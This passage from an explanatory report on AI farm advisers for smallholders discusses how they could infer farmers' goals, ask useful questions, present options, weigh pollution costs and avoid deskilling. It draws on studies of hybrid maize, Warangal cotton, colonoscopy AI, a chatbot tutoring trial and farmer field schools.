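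In the simulations, wrong assumptions about a person's options often didn't change what the robot did. The results were worst when the best option was one the robot wrongly thought the person had, and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. A farm adviser could easily make both mistakes if it assumes that a farmer could have bought fertilizer and doesn't know that she could have taken a job in town.

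An adviser may also mistake a farmer's errors for preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. Software that treats this person as nearly rational infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one. Similarly, an adviser might conclude that a farmer who keeps running out of money before planting doesn't care about the harvest.

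Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, report that their method recovered people's preferences accurately even when the behaviour it observed was not the best way to satisfy them. It could then find behaviour that satisfied those preferences better, which is what a farm adviser should do. But the method still needs a reasonable model of how people make mistakes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no realistic model of behaviour will be completely free of error, and the resulting problems may be manageable in some cases and practically insurmountable in others.

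More data on a farmer's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the farmer's goals. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several different reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, so researchers have to add strong assumptions that are hard to check. They also find relatively little work on inferring the goals of people who aren't perfectly rational. Even so, in some field experiments, models of this kind that were fitted to people not offered a programme accurately predicted how others would respond to it.

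The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and hills, and improved route recommendations by 16% to 24%. Farming is much harder. A map shows most of the roads a driver could have taken, but there is no comparable record of a farmer's options, such as whether she could have borrowed $60. She may also make only one or two planting decisions a year, which leaves few choices to learn from.

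A farmer's past choices are probably most useful for deciding what to ask. If the farmer has never bought fertilizer, the adviser can ask whether the reason was money, distance, the risk of a bad year or something else.

### Staying unsure and asking

An adviser could also consider several possible goals and ask a question only when the answer might change its advice. Researchers often describe this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is, so the machine can help more by learning it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of single answers, which discourages clarifying questions.

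Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told what the house should look like. It watches what the player does and learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player knocked out one block, it removed the others at that height. In simulations it cut the building actions the player needed from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

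The method depends on an accurate model of how people behave, so it still has the problems of inferring goals from choices. Mistakes on a farm, such as spreading too much fertilizer, are also much harder to undo than mistakes in Minecraft, where a player can remove a misplaced block at once.

The value of a question depends on what the adviser would do with the answer. Suppose the adviser thinks a day of the family's work is equally likely to be worth $1 or $5. Without asking, it would recommend B, which returns $387 on average, compared with an expected $377 for D. If it asks and the answer is $1, it would recommend D, which is then worth $467. If the answer is $5, D is worth only $287, so it would still recommend B. Asking therefore raises the expected return to $427, which makes the question worth $40, minus the trouble of answering it. Asking whether the farmer has $100 or $200 to spend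 would be worth nothing, because the adviser wouldn't recommend C either way.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. Its system lists several things the user might want, generates possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

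Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they spent the time improving an answer to the wrong question. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily ask a farmer about her cash, and developers may have to test for it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on whether they ask for missing information, and deducts four points out of ten if their questions miss the most important gap. A test like this would give a farm chatbot a higher score for asking about money before it recommends a dose.

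Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that is useful only when combined with another. They tested it on simulated users, who don't get tired or hide their savings.

### Showing the options

All the methods so far end with the adviser choosing for the farmer. It could instead show her what each option is likely to bring and let her choose. On the invented farm, compared with what she does now:

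- Half-rate fertilizer costs $60. She gains $120 in a good year and loses $30 in a bad one.
- Full-rate fertilizer costs $200. She gains $160 in a good year and loses $160 in a bad one.
- Labour-intensive planting costs $10 and 45 days. Each day earns about $5.10 in a good year and $2.90 in a bad one.

The adviser can produce this list from the likely harvests, prices and costs alone, without a value for k or for a day's work. The farmer can weigh what is on the list against things she may never have mentioned to the adviser, such as a sick parent or a plan to move to town.

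The history of decision-support tools gives some reason to prefer this approach. By the early 2000s, about 75% of Australian grain growers had a computer and could choose from hundreds of affordable farm software packages, but *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* notes that use of these packages had not grown with computer ownership as expected.

McCown (2002) looked for an explanation in nine attempts to build such tools, which led to 14 products. Some tools calculated the best plan for the farmer to follow, in effect replacing her own way of deciding. Family farmers resisted this, and some elaborate expert systems went completely unused. Farmers made more use of tools that fitted into their own decisions, for example by giving them information about their land that they couldn't otherwise get. They often learned what they needed from a tool and then stopped using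 it. A developer who counts active users would record this as a failure, though the farmer may have got everything she wanted.

Hochman and Carberry (2011), in *Emerging consensus on desirable characteristics of tools to support farmers' management*, reached similar conclusions in Australia. They listed lessons from earlier research and five current projects, then surveyed 23 people involved in developing, delivering or funding the tools. The respondents agreed that a tool should educate farmers' intuition instead of replacing it, and let them experiment with options instead of presenting an "optimised" solution. These are mainly the views of people on the supply side, so they are weaker evidence than a trial of both designs with farmers would be. The strongest support was for planning what happens to a tool when its first funding runs out.

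One Australian project changed its approach to suit farmers' own decisions. *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2009) covers 17 years of the project's work with a crop simulator. The researchers set up the simulator with the soil and weather of the farmer's own field, and offered the results as a service to support decisions instead of selling software for the farmer to use alone. This work led to a commercial service called Yield Prophet.

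A simpler tool, Australian CliMate, lets farmers search weather records for, say, the percentage of years in which at least 25 mm of rain fell within three days at planting time. According to *Experiences in Developing a Decision Support Tool for Agricultural Decision-Makers* (2025), the designers deliberately left the answers to the user, and more than 20,000 people have registered since 2013. Those who register don't necessarily use it regularly, though, and consultants and insurers dominate the 100 heaviest users.

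Showing options also has problems. A list of outcomes is harder to follow than an instruction, especially over the phone. About a third of the farmers Collis and colleagues surveyed said the chatbots' information was not easy to understand, and less educated farmers were more likely to say so. Farmers can also misjudge odds or overlook something important, as the seaweed farmers overlooked pod size.

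Whoever draws up the list also has a lot of influence. If a fertilizer company shows only B and C, the farmer can choose how much fertilizer to buy but not whether to buy any.

Van den Ban argues in *Supporting Farmers, Decision Making Processes by Agricultural Extension* that different kinds of decision need different kinds of support. A farmer who asks whether a herbicide will kill her sesame needs a clear yes or no, not a list of options. If she is planning a season, a good adviser could ask about her cash and labour, rule out what she can't manage, and show her two or three of the remaining options. It could still suggest planting by the labour-intensive method if her family has time, and using half-rate fertilizer if not. The Nigerian trial of a chatbot that explains risk will test one part of this approach.

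### When the public has different goals

So far, only the farmer's own goals have counted. Designers can also include the people who drink from a river that her fertilizer pollutes, by subtracting the damage:

score = return to the farmer − cost of the damage to others

Suppose half-rate fertilizer (B) does $15 of damage to the river each year, and labour-intensive planting (D) does none. Counting the damage lowers B's score from $387 to $372, so the adviser recommends D, which scores $377. This is better for society, but the farmer works 45 extra days and ends up $10 worse off after subtracting the value of her labour. If the adviser shows her only its recommendation, she won't know that she has done this for people downstream.

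The environmental charges in Charan and colleagues' reward are calculated this way, by multiplying the crop simulator's measure of each kind of damage by a "shadow cost" per unit. The charges cover nitrogen leaching, loss of soil carbon, waterlogging, excess nitrogen and water draining below the roots.

Charan and colleagues penalise waterlogging and excess nitrogen because they harm the crop and waste inputs, which are costs to the farmer. The simulated harvest and the fertilizer bill should already reflect some of that harm, so the score may count it twice. A single total also hides the difference between these costs and harm to the public, such as nitrogen in rivers.

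The conflict is often small. On the invented field from the fertilizer calculations, using 45 kg of nitrogen per hectare instead of the most profitable 50 kg would cost the farmer only 75 cents. Many farmers would probably accept that loss for a cleaner river if somebody told them about the trade-off. The conflict is more serious when the public would benefit from a much larger cut in nitrogen, or when the farmer has to do a lot more work.

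### Who should choose the weights?

At present, the person who writes the software often chooses its goals. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, scores simulated maize on its yield, minus weighted amounts of nitrogen, irrigation water and nitrate leaching. The weights for yield, nitrogen and water come from market prices in Florida. Yang describes the leaching weight as a penalty for environmental harm but gives no figure for it alongside the others. Readers would need that figure to work out how much profit the software would give up to prevent a kilogram of leaching.

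The choice of measure can change which system looks better. In simulations for Zaragoza, Spain, Yang's system produced 5.6% more maize than an earlier system but had a 3.7% lower economic score.

The farm family should choose the weights on its own goals, because it will live with the results. Neither the family nor a software company has a special right to decide how much pollution other people must put up with. A government that voters can remove should make that decision. It can subsidise fertilizer to get more grain, or it can tax fertilizer, pay farmers to use less or set a legal limit to get a cleaner river. The adviser can include these policies in its calculations. In the example above, a payment of a little over $10 would make D the better choice for the farmer as well.

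An AI adviser should show the farmer the pollution her choices could cause, but not hide that damage in the score it uses to choose its advice. Many governments don't tax or inspect small farms to control pollution, and doing so for millions of farms is expensive. Changing one weight in a popular chatbot's score costs almost nothing and could prevent a lot of pollution, while a chatbot that ignores river pollution may help millions of farmers pollute more efficiently. But if the damage is hidden in the score, a farmer might give up income she can't spare for a purpose she never agreed to.

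The developer could disclose the adviser's goals fairly simply by publishing each goal in the score, its weight in money, and who chose that weight. For each recommendation, the software could run the calculation again with the weights on public goals set to zero. If the recommendation changes, the adviser could tell the farmer, for example, that one plan is best for her income, while another would earn her $10 less but keep fertilizer out of the river.

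Farmers also need to know who will see their answers. McCown expected that these tools would one day also help regulators restrict and document what farmers do. That use can be legitimate, but it is hard to combine with personal advice. If a farmer suspects that an inspector or a lender will read what she tells the chatbot about her fertilizer and savings, she has a good reason not to tell it the truth.

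## Deskilling and the loss of local expertise

A farmer still has to judge the options an AI adviser shows her. To do that, she has to know roughly how her soil behaves, what a healthy plant looks like and whether last year's plan made money. If she gets most of her answers from a phone for ten years, she may lose that knowledge.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to judge and decide for oneself, or of the conditions for acquiring that ability. A farmer who always sends the app a photograph may get worse at telling insect damage from drought. Her son may never learn to tell them apart, because he already had the app when he took over the farm. A skill can also stop being useful, as when a farmer buys good seed every year and no longer needs to know how to select it from her own harvest. A village can lose knowledge that its members used to share, such as which old variety survives late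 rain.

Shared knowledge can disappear even if each person changes only a little. Suppose each of 100 farmers in a village has a 5% chance of trying something new in a given season. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them will, and the neighbours can see how it turns out. If good advice cuts each farmer's chance to 0.5%, nobody tries anything new in about six seasons out of ten.

### Hybrid maize in the United States

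In the early 20th century, most American farmers planted maize seed saved from their own harvest. Hybrid maize, a cross between inbred lines, yielded more, but seed saved from it usually did worse, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. This created the commercial seed market (Farm Progress, 2009). Hybrids rose from 13% of maize seed in 1937 to 88% in 1945, according to Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*.

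The historian Deborah Fitzgerald argued in *Farmers Deskilled* (1993) that this change turned skilled farmers into passive customers. Many had developed their own varieties and worked with public plant breeders. In 1936, the seed company Funk Bros. told them in its catalogue that they might not know which strain to order, and promised to supply "the hybrid best adapted to your locality". A modern AI adviser makes farmers much the same offer for many more decisions.

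These farmers may not have been worse off. They no longer bred maize, but they could buy seed from professional breeders who had far more varieties to draw on. They could also still test what they bought. When Iowa farmers first tried hybrids, they typically planted them on only 30% of their maize land. The anthropologist Stephen Brush has asked whether today's Corn Belt farmers are less knowledgeable than their grandparents, who saved seed but didn't have to deal with futures markets, large loans and government regulations.

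Seed selection is therefore mostly a skill that farmers stopped needing. They came to depend more on seed companies, but they could still tell whether a company's seed did well on their land.

### Cotton fads in Warangal

Cotton growers in southern India needed that ability and didn't have it. Anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone's *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (2007) draws on about 45 weeks of fieldwork and three household surveys in up to nine villages. Farmers there bought hybrid cotton seed every year from more than 800 shops. Over three years, 37 of those shops sold 125 brands. Of the 78 brands on their shelves in 2005, only 24 had been there in 2003. Companies sometimes sold identical seed under different names, or different seed under the same name.

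Farmers mostly didn't test the seed first. In 2003, 59% of the seeds they chose were ones they had never planted before. Among households that tried a new seed that year, 70% planted it on all their cotton land.

The result was a series of local fads. In the village of Kalleda, a brand called Gemini became the favourite in 2004 and had almost vanished a year later. The fad never reached Ravuru, less than four kilometres away, where farmers had similar soil and used the same markets. None of the 12 Gemini growers Stone interviewed could name a trait that had attracted them, beyond the hope of a good yield. But the main distributor earned a high margin on Gemini and recommended it strongly, and the company gave scratch cards with prizes to farmers who bought early.

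In Gudeppad, another village, a marketer gave a respected farmer a free box of Chitra seed, then brought other farmers to see his field. Chitra became the village's most popular seed brand the next year. Of 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing it, 16 named that farmer. He told Stone that Chitra had yielded about 1,500 kg per acre, while three of his other brands had yielded about 1,400 kg, a difference too small for visitors to see.

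The largest fad was for Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to produce its own insecticide. Its share of sales in the surveyed shops rose from 1% to 62% between 2003 and 2005. Monsanto, which developed the technology, presented such growth as proof that farmers had tested the seed and found it worked. But when Stone asked growers of the most popular Bt brand how big its cotton bolls would be, 83% said they knew, and fewer than half of those were right.

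Stone defines agricultural skill as the ability to perform with a technology under changing conditions. He argues that farmers can't develop it if the technology gives inconsistent results, if they can't tell exactly what they have bought, or if products change faster than people can learn about them. All three conditions held for cotton seed in Warangal. In factory deskilling, a machine takes over the task and the worker no longer needs the skill, but the cotton growers still needed theirs because they had to choose a seed every year.

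### Had the farmers lost anything?

Ten researchers published comments alongside Stone's article, and several doubted that the farmers had been more skilled in the past. The political scientist Ronald Herring pointed out that Indian cotton yields had long been the lowest in the world, so earlier farmers may have planted the same poor seed out of habit. If so, losing the old way of choosing seed might have helped them. Robert Tripp, who studies seed systems, warned against encouraging farmers to rediscover skills "they may never have had".

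Stone had no record of how Warangal farmers chose cotton seed before hybrids became widespread in the early 1990s. He replied that the older varieties gave lower but more predictable yields, and that farmers had known what they were planting. That is plausible, but his surveys show only that farmers couldn't learn about this particular seed, which is closer to never acquiring a skill than to losing one.

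Other commentators thought copying might be sensible. If the brands were much alike, a farmer would lose little by following the crowd, and richer neighbours might have tested the seed already. Stone answered that the brands did differ. A disease in 2004 badly damaged some but not others, and fake seed could ruin a whole crop. Larger farmers also tended to plant new seeds more often than smaller ones, without testing them on small plots first, so their neighbours were copying untested choices.

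This is the strongest part of Stone's case. Farmers can rely on copying one another only if someone in the chain has tested what they copy.

The anthropologist David Mosse objected to the word "fad". He suggested that buying a brand could also express loyalty to a relative or patron, or a wish to seem modern. A farmer who depends on a shopkeeper for credit may have a good reason, unrelated to cotton, to buy what he recommends. Stone accepted that such ties mattered in Kalleda, but didn't think they could explain why the favourite brands changed every year.

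The new technology also did not have to deskill farmers. Farmers in Gujarat, in western India, bred their own Bt cotton from an unapproved variety and tested the crosses in their fields. Stone calls this "reskilling". But another commentator, Esha Shah, noted that the hybrid seed industry there relied on poorly paid children, mostly girls, to pollinate the plants by hand.

### Three ways to learn

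In later work, Stone distinguishes three ways in which farmers learn:

| Kind of learning | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The farmer observes what works on local farms | She plants a new seed on one strip and weighs the harvest |
| Social | She follows people because of their standing or their numbers | She plants what a respected neighbour plants |
| Didactic | Someone from outside the farming community instructs or persuades her | An officer, a shopkeeper or a chatbot recommends a seed |

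Farmers learn both by testing and by copying others, and the two work together. No one learns to farm from scratch, and a farmer who copies her mother benefits from tests her grandmother made. In Warangal, farmers kept copying others after they had largely stopped testing.

Stone treats outside advice as a separate category because the people who give it have their own interests, which never fully match the farmers'. A shop may want to sell seed, and a charity may need good figures for its funders. But the mismatch can be small enough that the advice is still well worth having. For example, an agronomist who wants to publish a paper can still correctly identify a disease.

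Stone (2022), in *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy*, applied these ideas to digital farming. Stone is concerned about software that collects data from individual farms and uses it to take over decisions. *Big data arrives on the farm* (2022) quotes his definition of autonomy as "farmers being able to learn and make decisions according to their own interests". Farmers usually do this together, by watching one another's fields and discussing what they see, so autonomy in his sense doesn't mean that each farmer decides alone.

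Personal advice could make it harder for farmers to learn from each other. If an app tells a farmer to use 50 kg of nitrogen because of a test on her own soil, her neighbour learns little by copying her. Companies might also recruit the best farmers first, leaving the others with nobody to learn from. This loss would be justified if personal advice were much better than local advice, but in the Mexican soil-test trial, advice based on the average local soil worked about as well as advice for each plot.

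Some decisions only work if farmers make them together. In Bali, rice growers used to coordinate their planting so that many fields lay fallow at the same time, which left pests with little to eat. During the Green Revolution, outside experts persuaded them to ignore these arrangements, and pest numbers rose sharply. An AI adviser that chose the best planting date for each field separately could easily repeat the mistake.

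Stone acknowledges that much of his argument about digital farming is speculative, because researchers have barely studied its effects on small farms. One of his examples of systems that take over farmers' decisions, the phone service Ama Krushi, also helped farmers by reducing severe crop losses in Odisha. The trial of that service didn't measure whether farmers became better or worse at deciding for themselves, so Stone could still be right about deskilling.

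Other scholars question whether autonomy is the right goal. *Autonomy and repeasantization* (2022) argues that researchers should look at what kind of dependence people have, since some kinds are exploitative and others are vital to a good life. A farmer loses little by depending on a weather forecast, but she has more to fear from depending on one company for advice, credit and a buyer.

### What AI changes

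Older decision-support tools usually answered one kind of question. A chatbot will answer almost anything at any hour, so a farmer has fewer occasions to work things out for herself. But she can also keep asking it to explain its advice without taking up a busy extension officer's time.

Chatbots also share some of the features that made cotton seed hard to learn about. The same question can get different answers on different days. Users often can't tell which model is behind an app, as in the case of the ruined sesame in Anhui. Developers may replace the model several times under the same name before a farmer has seen the results of one season's advice, so what she learns about which answers to trust may no longer apply.

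There is very little direct evidence on whether farmers lose skills by relying on AI advice. Studies of FarmerChat and similar services in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured use, satisfaction and whether people followed the advice. They didn't test whether regular users could diagnose a sick plant or plan a season without the chatbot. Good evidence on extension officers is just as hard to find. Mr Wu's account hints at deskilling, since he stopped checking his app's answers, but he is one man and may not have known much about herbicides to begin with.

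The FarmerChat trial in Kenya could provide some evidence of deskilling because it continues for three months after farmers lose access to the app. Researchers could use those months to test what farmers can do without it. The trial in Ethiopia measures farmers' confidence in their decisions, which is less informative because farmers can become more confident while losing skill.

For now, the closest evidence comes from hospitals and schools.

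### Doctors who used AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

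The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from before the change with 648 later ones done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

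The random assignment doesn't show whether AI caused the fall, because it only decided which later examinations used AI. The main comparison is between two periods, and patients or workloads could have changed in between. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, which makes a purely local cause less likely, though the size of the fall varied greatly. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that AI "might" reduce detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

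A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
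|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no difference between the doctors' results before and after they used AI, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so skill might fall while people rely on AI and recover once they work alone again. The Norwegian results are also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five percentage points in either group, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

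The evidence for deskilling is weaker than some headlines suggest. Scientific American reported that AI reliance "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers", and that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills. The worry is reasonable, but the survey can't show that physicians are actually losing skills.

These results probably apply best to extension officers who diagnose crops from photographs. Like the doctors, they examine many cases for small visual signs. In the Ghanaian system Pezego, officers check the AI's pest advice before farmers see it. If relying on the AI's drafts made officers worse at diagnosis, they would catch fewer of its errors, even if the procedure stayed the same.

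The results apply less well to a farmer planning a season. A doctor may do hundreds of examinations a year, while a farmer makes one or two planting decisions. The farmer has less practice to lose but would need much longer to regain it.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Turkey that tested whether people learn a skill in the first place if AI is there to help. Nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes practised in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Others used a tutor version with teacher-written hints and instructions not to give away the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

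During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and didn't seem to realise that they had learned less. The tutor group did about as well as the group without AI.

Classes were assigned to the three groups at random, so this is better evidence of causation than the Polish study. It concerns failing to learn a skill, so the closest farming case is someone growing an unfamiliar crop. A chatbot could help her get a good first harvest while she learns little about the crop, and she might think she had learned a lot.

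But she isn't taking an exam, and if the app will always be there and gives good advice, she may do better by using it than by learning everything herself. The result matters more to her if the service could close, if her phone often has no signal, or if she needs the knowledge to notice bad advice. She also has a stronger reason than a bored student to think about the answer, because she is spending her own money.

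Early training with AI doesn't always have this effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on measures of quality. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. A system that points at a growth may also teach more than one that gives a finished answer, because the trainee still has to examine it.

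### Can advice teach?

Advice sometimes makes farmers more skilled. The Indonesian seaweed farmers improved their methods after researchers pointed out something the farmers had overlooked. Some Australian farmers learned what they needed from a decision-support tool and then stopped using it.

Farmer field schools provide a larger test. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization introduced them in Indonesia in 1989, when heavy insecticide use was killing the natural enemies of a major rice pest. About 25 farmers meet weekly for a season to compare a plot managed in the usual way with one where they inspect the crop before deciding whether to spray. They count the insects, discuss their findings and agree on what to do next. Stone would class this as didactic learning, because outsiders organise it, but its purpose is to make farmers better at learning from their own fields.

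Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014), in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, reviewed evidence from many countries. On average, farmers who attended field schools knew more, used about 23% less pesticide, harvested about 13% more and earned about 19% more profit.

These averages come mostly from small projects that researchers evaluated soon after the training. The few long-term studies of large programmes didn't find the same gains, and neighbours who hadn't attended seldom benefited. Many of the studies were also open to bias, because the farmers who attended may have been keener or better off from the start.

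Indonesia's own programme is the best-known disappointment. *Sending Farmers Back to School* (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, 2004) compared surveys of rice growers from 1991 and 1999 and found no significant improvement in yields or reduction in pesticide use, either among farmers who had attended a school or among their neighbours. A companion study by the same researchers found that attendees had learned a little about pest management, but that this knowledge hadn't spread to other villagers.

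One explanation is that a programme loses quality as it grows, because it needs thousands of good trainers. Another is that this kind of knowledge is hard to pass on in conversation. A farmer can tell her neighbour to plant a certain seed, but she would have to take him into the field several times to explain when it has enough spiders to control its pests.

Field schools show that farmers can learn from advice, at least when they take part in a good programme, but that doesn't show they can learn from a chatbot. An AI adviser could lower the cost of answering questions, but much of the learning in a field school comes from a group of neighbours comparing two real plots over a whole season.

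### When nobody can spot the wrong target

Deskilling makes a badly chosen target harder to detect. On the invented field from the fertilizer calculations, profit was highest at 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare and yield was highest at 100 kg. Suppose a farmer has always used 50 kg and her new adviser recommends 100. She harvests 375 kg more maize but earns $75 less. She may notice the loss if she remembers what she used to spend and earn.

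Suppose her daughter takes over the farm and has only ever used 100 kg. The maize looks excellent, every neighbour with the same app also uses 100 kg, and nobody knows how 50 kg would have done. The daughter never had the comparison that would reveal the problem. She would also be less able to protect herself by ignoring bad advice, since she couldn't tell which advice was bad.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong doesn't help a farmer much in judging whether its advice is wrong for a particular field.

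When farmers all follow the same advice, the adviser's developers can also lose the data they need to compare it with alternatives. If some farmers in a district use 30 kg of nitrogen and others use 60 or 100, a recommendation model can use their records to estimate how the crop responds. Once they all use 100 kg as advised, new records won't show how the crop responds to lower rates. The developers could keep improving the model's yield forecasts without discovering that farmers would earn more with half the fertilizer.

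Some local knowledge was never in the records. When a commentator suggested in 2007 that information technology might help Warangal's cotton growers, Stone replied that the technology could report market prices or identify an unfamiliar disease, but he doubted that any expert in the city knew which of 134 cotton seeds a farmer should plant that year. A language model, however capable, would have the same difficulty if nobody had tested the seeds.

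Digital tools could also preserve knowledge that would otherwise disappear. An app could record an old farmer's account of which variety survives late rain, or collect results from thousands of fields. Developers would have to design it for this purpose, and farmers would have to keep using practices that differ from its advice.

### Designs that preserve learning

An adviser can give reasons that the farmer can reuse. "Apply urea on Tuesday" helps her only once, but if the adviser also tells her to wait until the leaves turn a certain shade of green, she can make the next decision herself. The leaf colour chart in Bangladesh works this way.

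Reasons can also mislead. The language model's unsupported reasoning about costs in the Japanese rice study could have done so. A useful reason is one the farmer can check, such as the price the adviser assumed for maize.

The adviser could also ask the farmer what she thinks before it answers. If she has sent a photograph of damaged leaves, it might ask whether she has found larvae in the plant and show her where to look. The Turkish trial gives some support for such hints, though the tutor only prevented a loss of learning and didn't leave students better off than ordinary practice. A farmer may find the questions irritating, especially if she already knows the answer or is paying for data.

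Prompting a farmer to run small trials is probably the most promising idea, because it restores the comparison she needs. If the adviser recommends 100 kg of nitrogen instead of her usual 50, it could suggest trying the higher rate on a tenth of a hectare. That would limit her loss to $7.50, compared with $75 on a whole hectare.

A trial that measured only the harvest would still mislead her. The treated strip would produce 37.5 kg more maize than it would have at her usual rate, and she would see the loss only if she also counted the extra $15 of fertilizer. The adviser should therefore ask her to record her spending and hours worked, or it will teach her to judge her farm by the same wrong target.

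Chance is a bigger problem. In Stone's data, cotton yields averaged 7.9 quintals per acre, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Suppose a farmer's plots varied that much and one seed yielded one quintal per acre more than another on average. If she planted one plot of each, the worse seed would yield more about 42% of the time. With 50 plots of each, this would happen about 6% of the time. Plots on the same farm usually vary less, so she would learn more from her own trial than this calculation suggests, but she would still learn much more by pooling results with her neighbours.

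An AI adviser could organise local trials fairly cheaply. It could ask 50 farmers with similar land to try the same two options, collect their results, and send everyone a summary of harvests, costs and hours. This would revive some of the social learning Stone describes, because farmers would be copying what people nearby had tested. It would also keep the developers' records varied enough to learn from.

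Tripp notes that many farmers in Warangal had too little land to set aside for a trial, and that the smallest packet of Bt seed cost $38. A service that wants poor farmers to experiment may have to provide smaller packets and cover any losses. Some skills aren't worth this expense. Farmers probably have most to gain from still being able to recognise common problems, get through a season if the service fails, and tell whether the advice is helping them.

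We have little evidence on how well any of these designs would work in an AI adviser for smallholders. To find out, researchers could give some villages an adviser that only answers questions and others one that also explains and suggests trials, then switch both off for a few weeks and ask farmers to diagnose plants and compare plans. Developers have little incentive to run such a test if their funders count active users.
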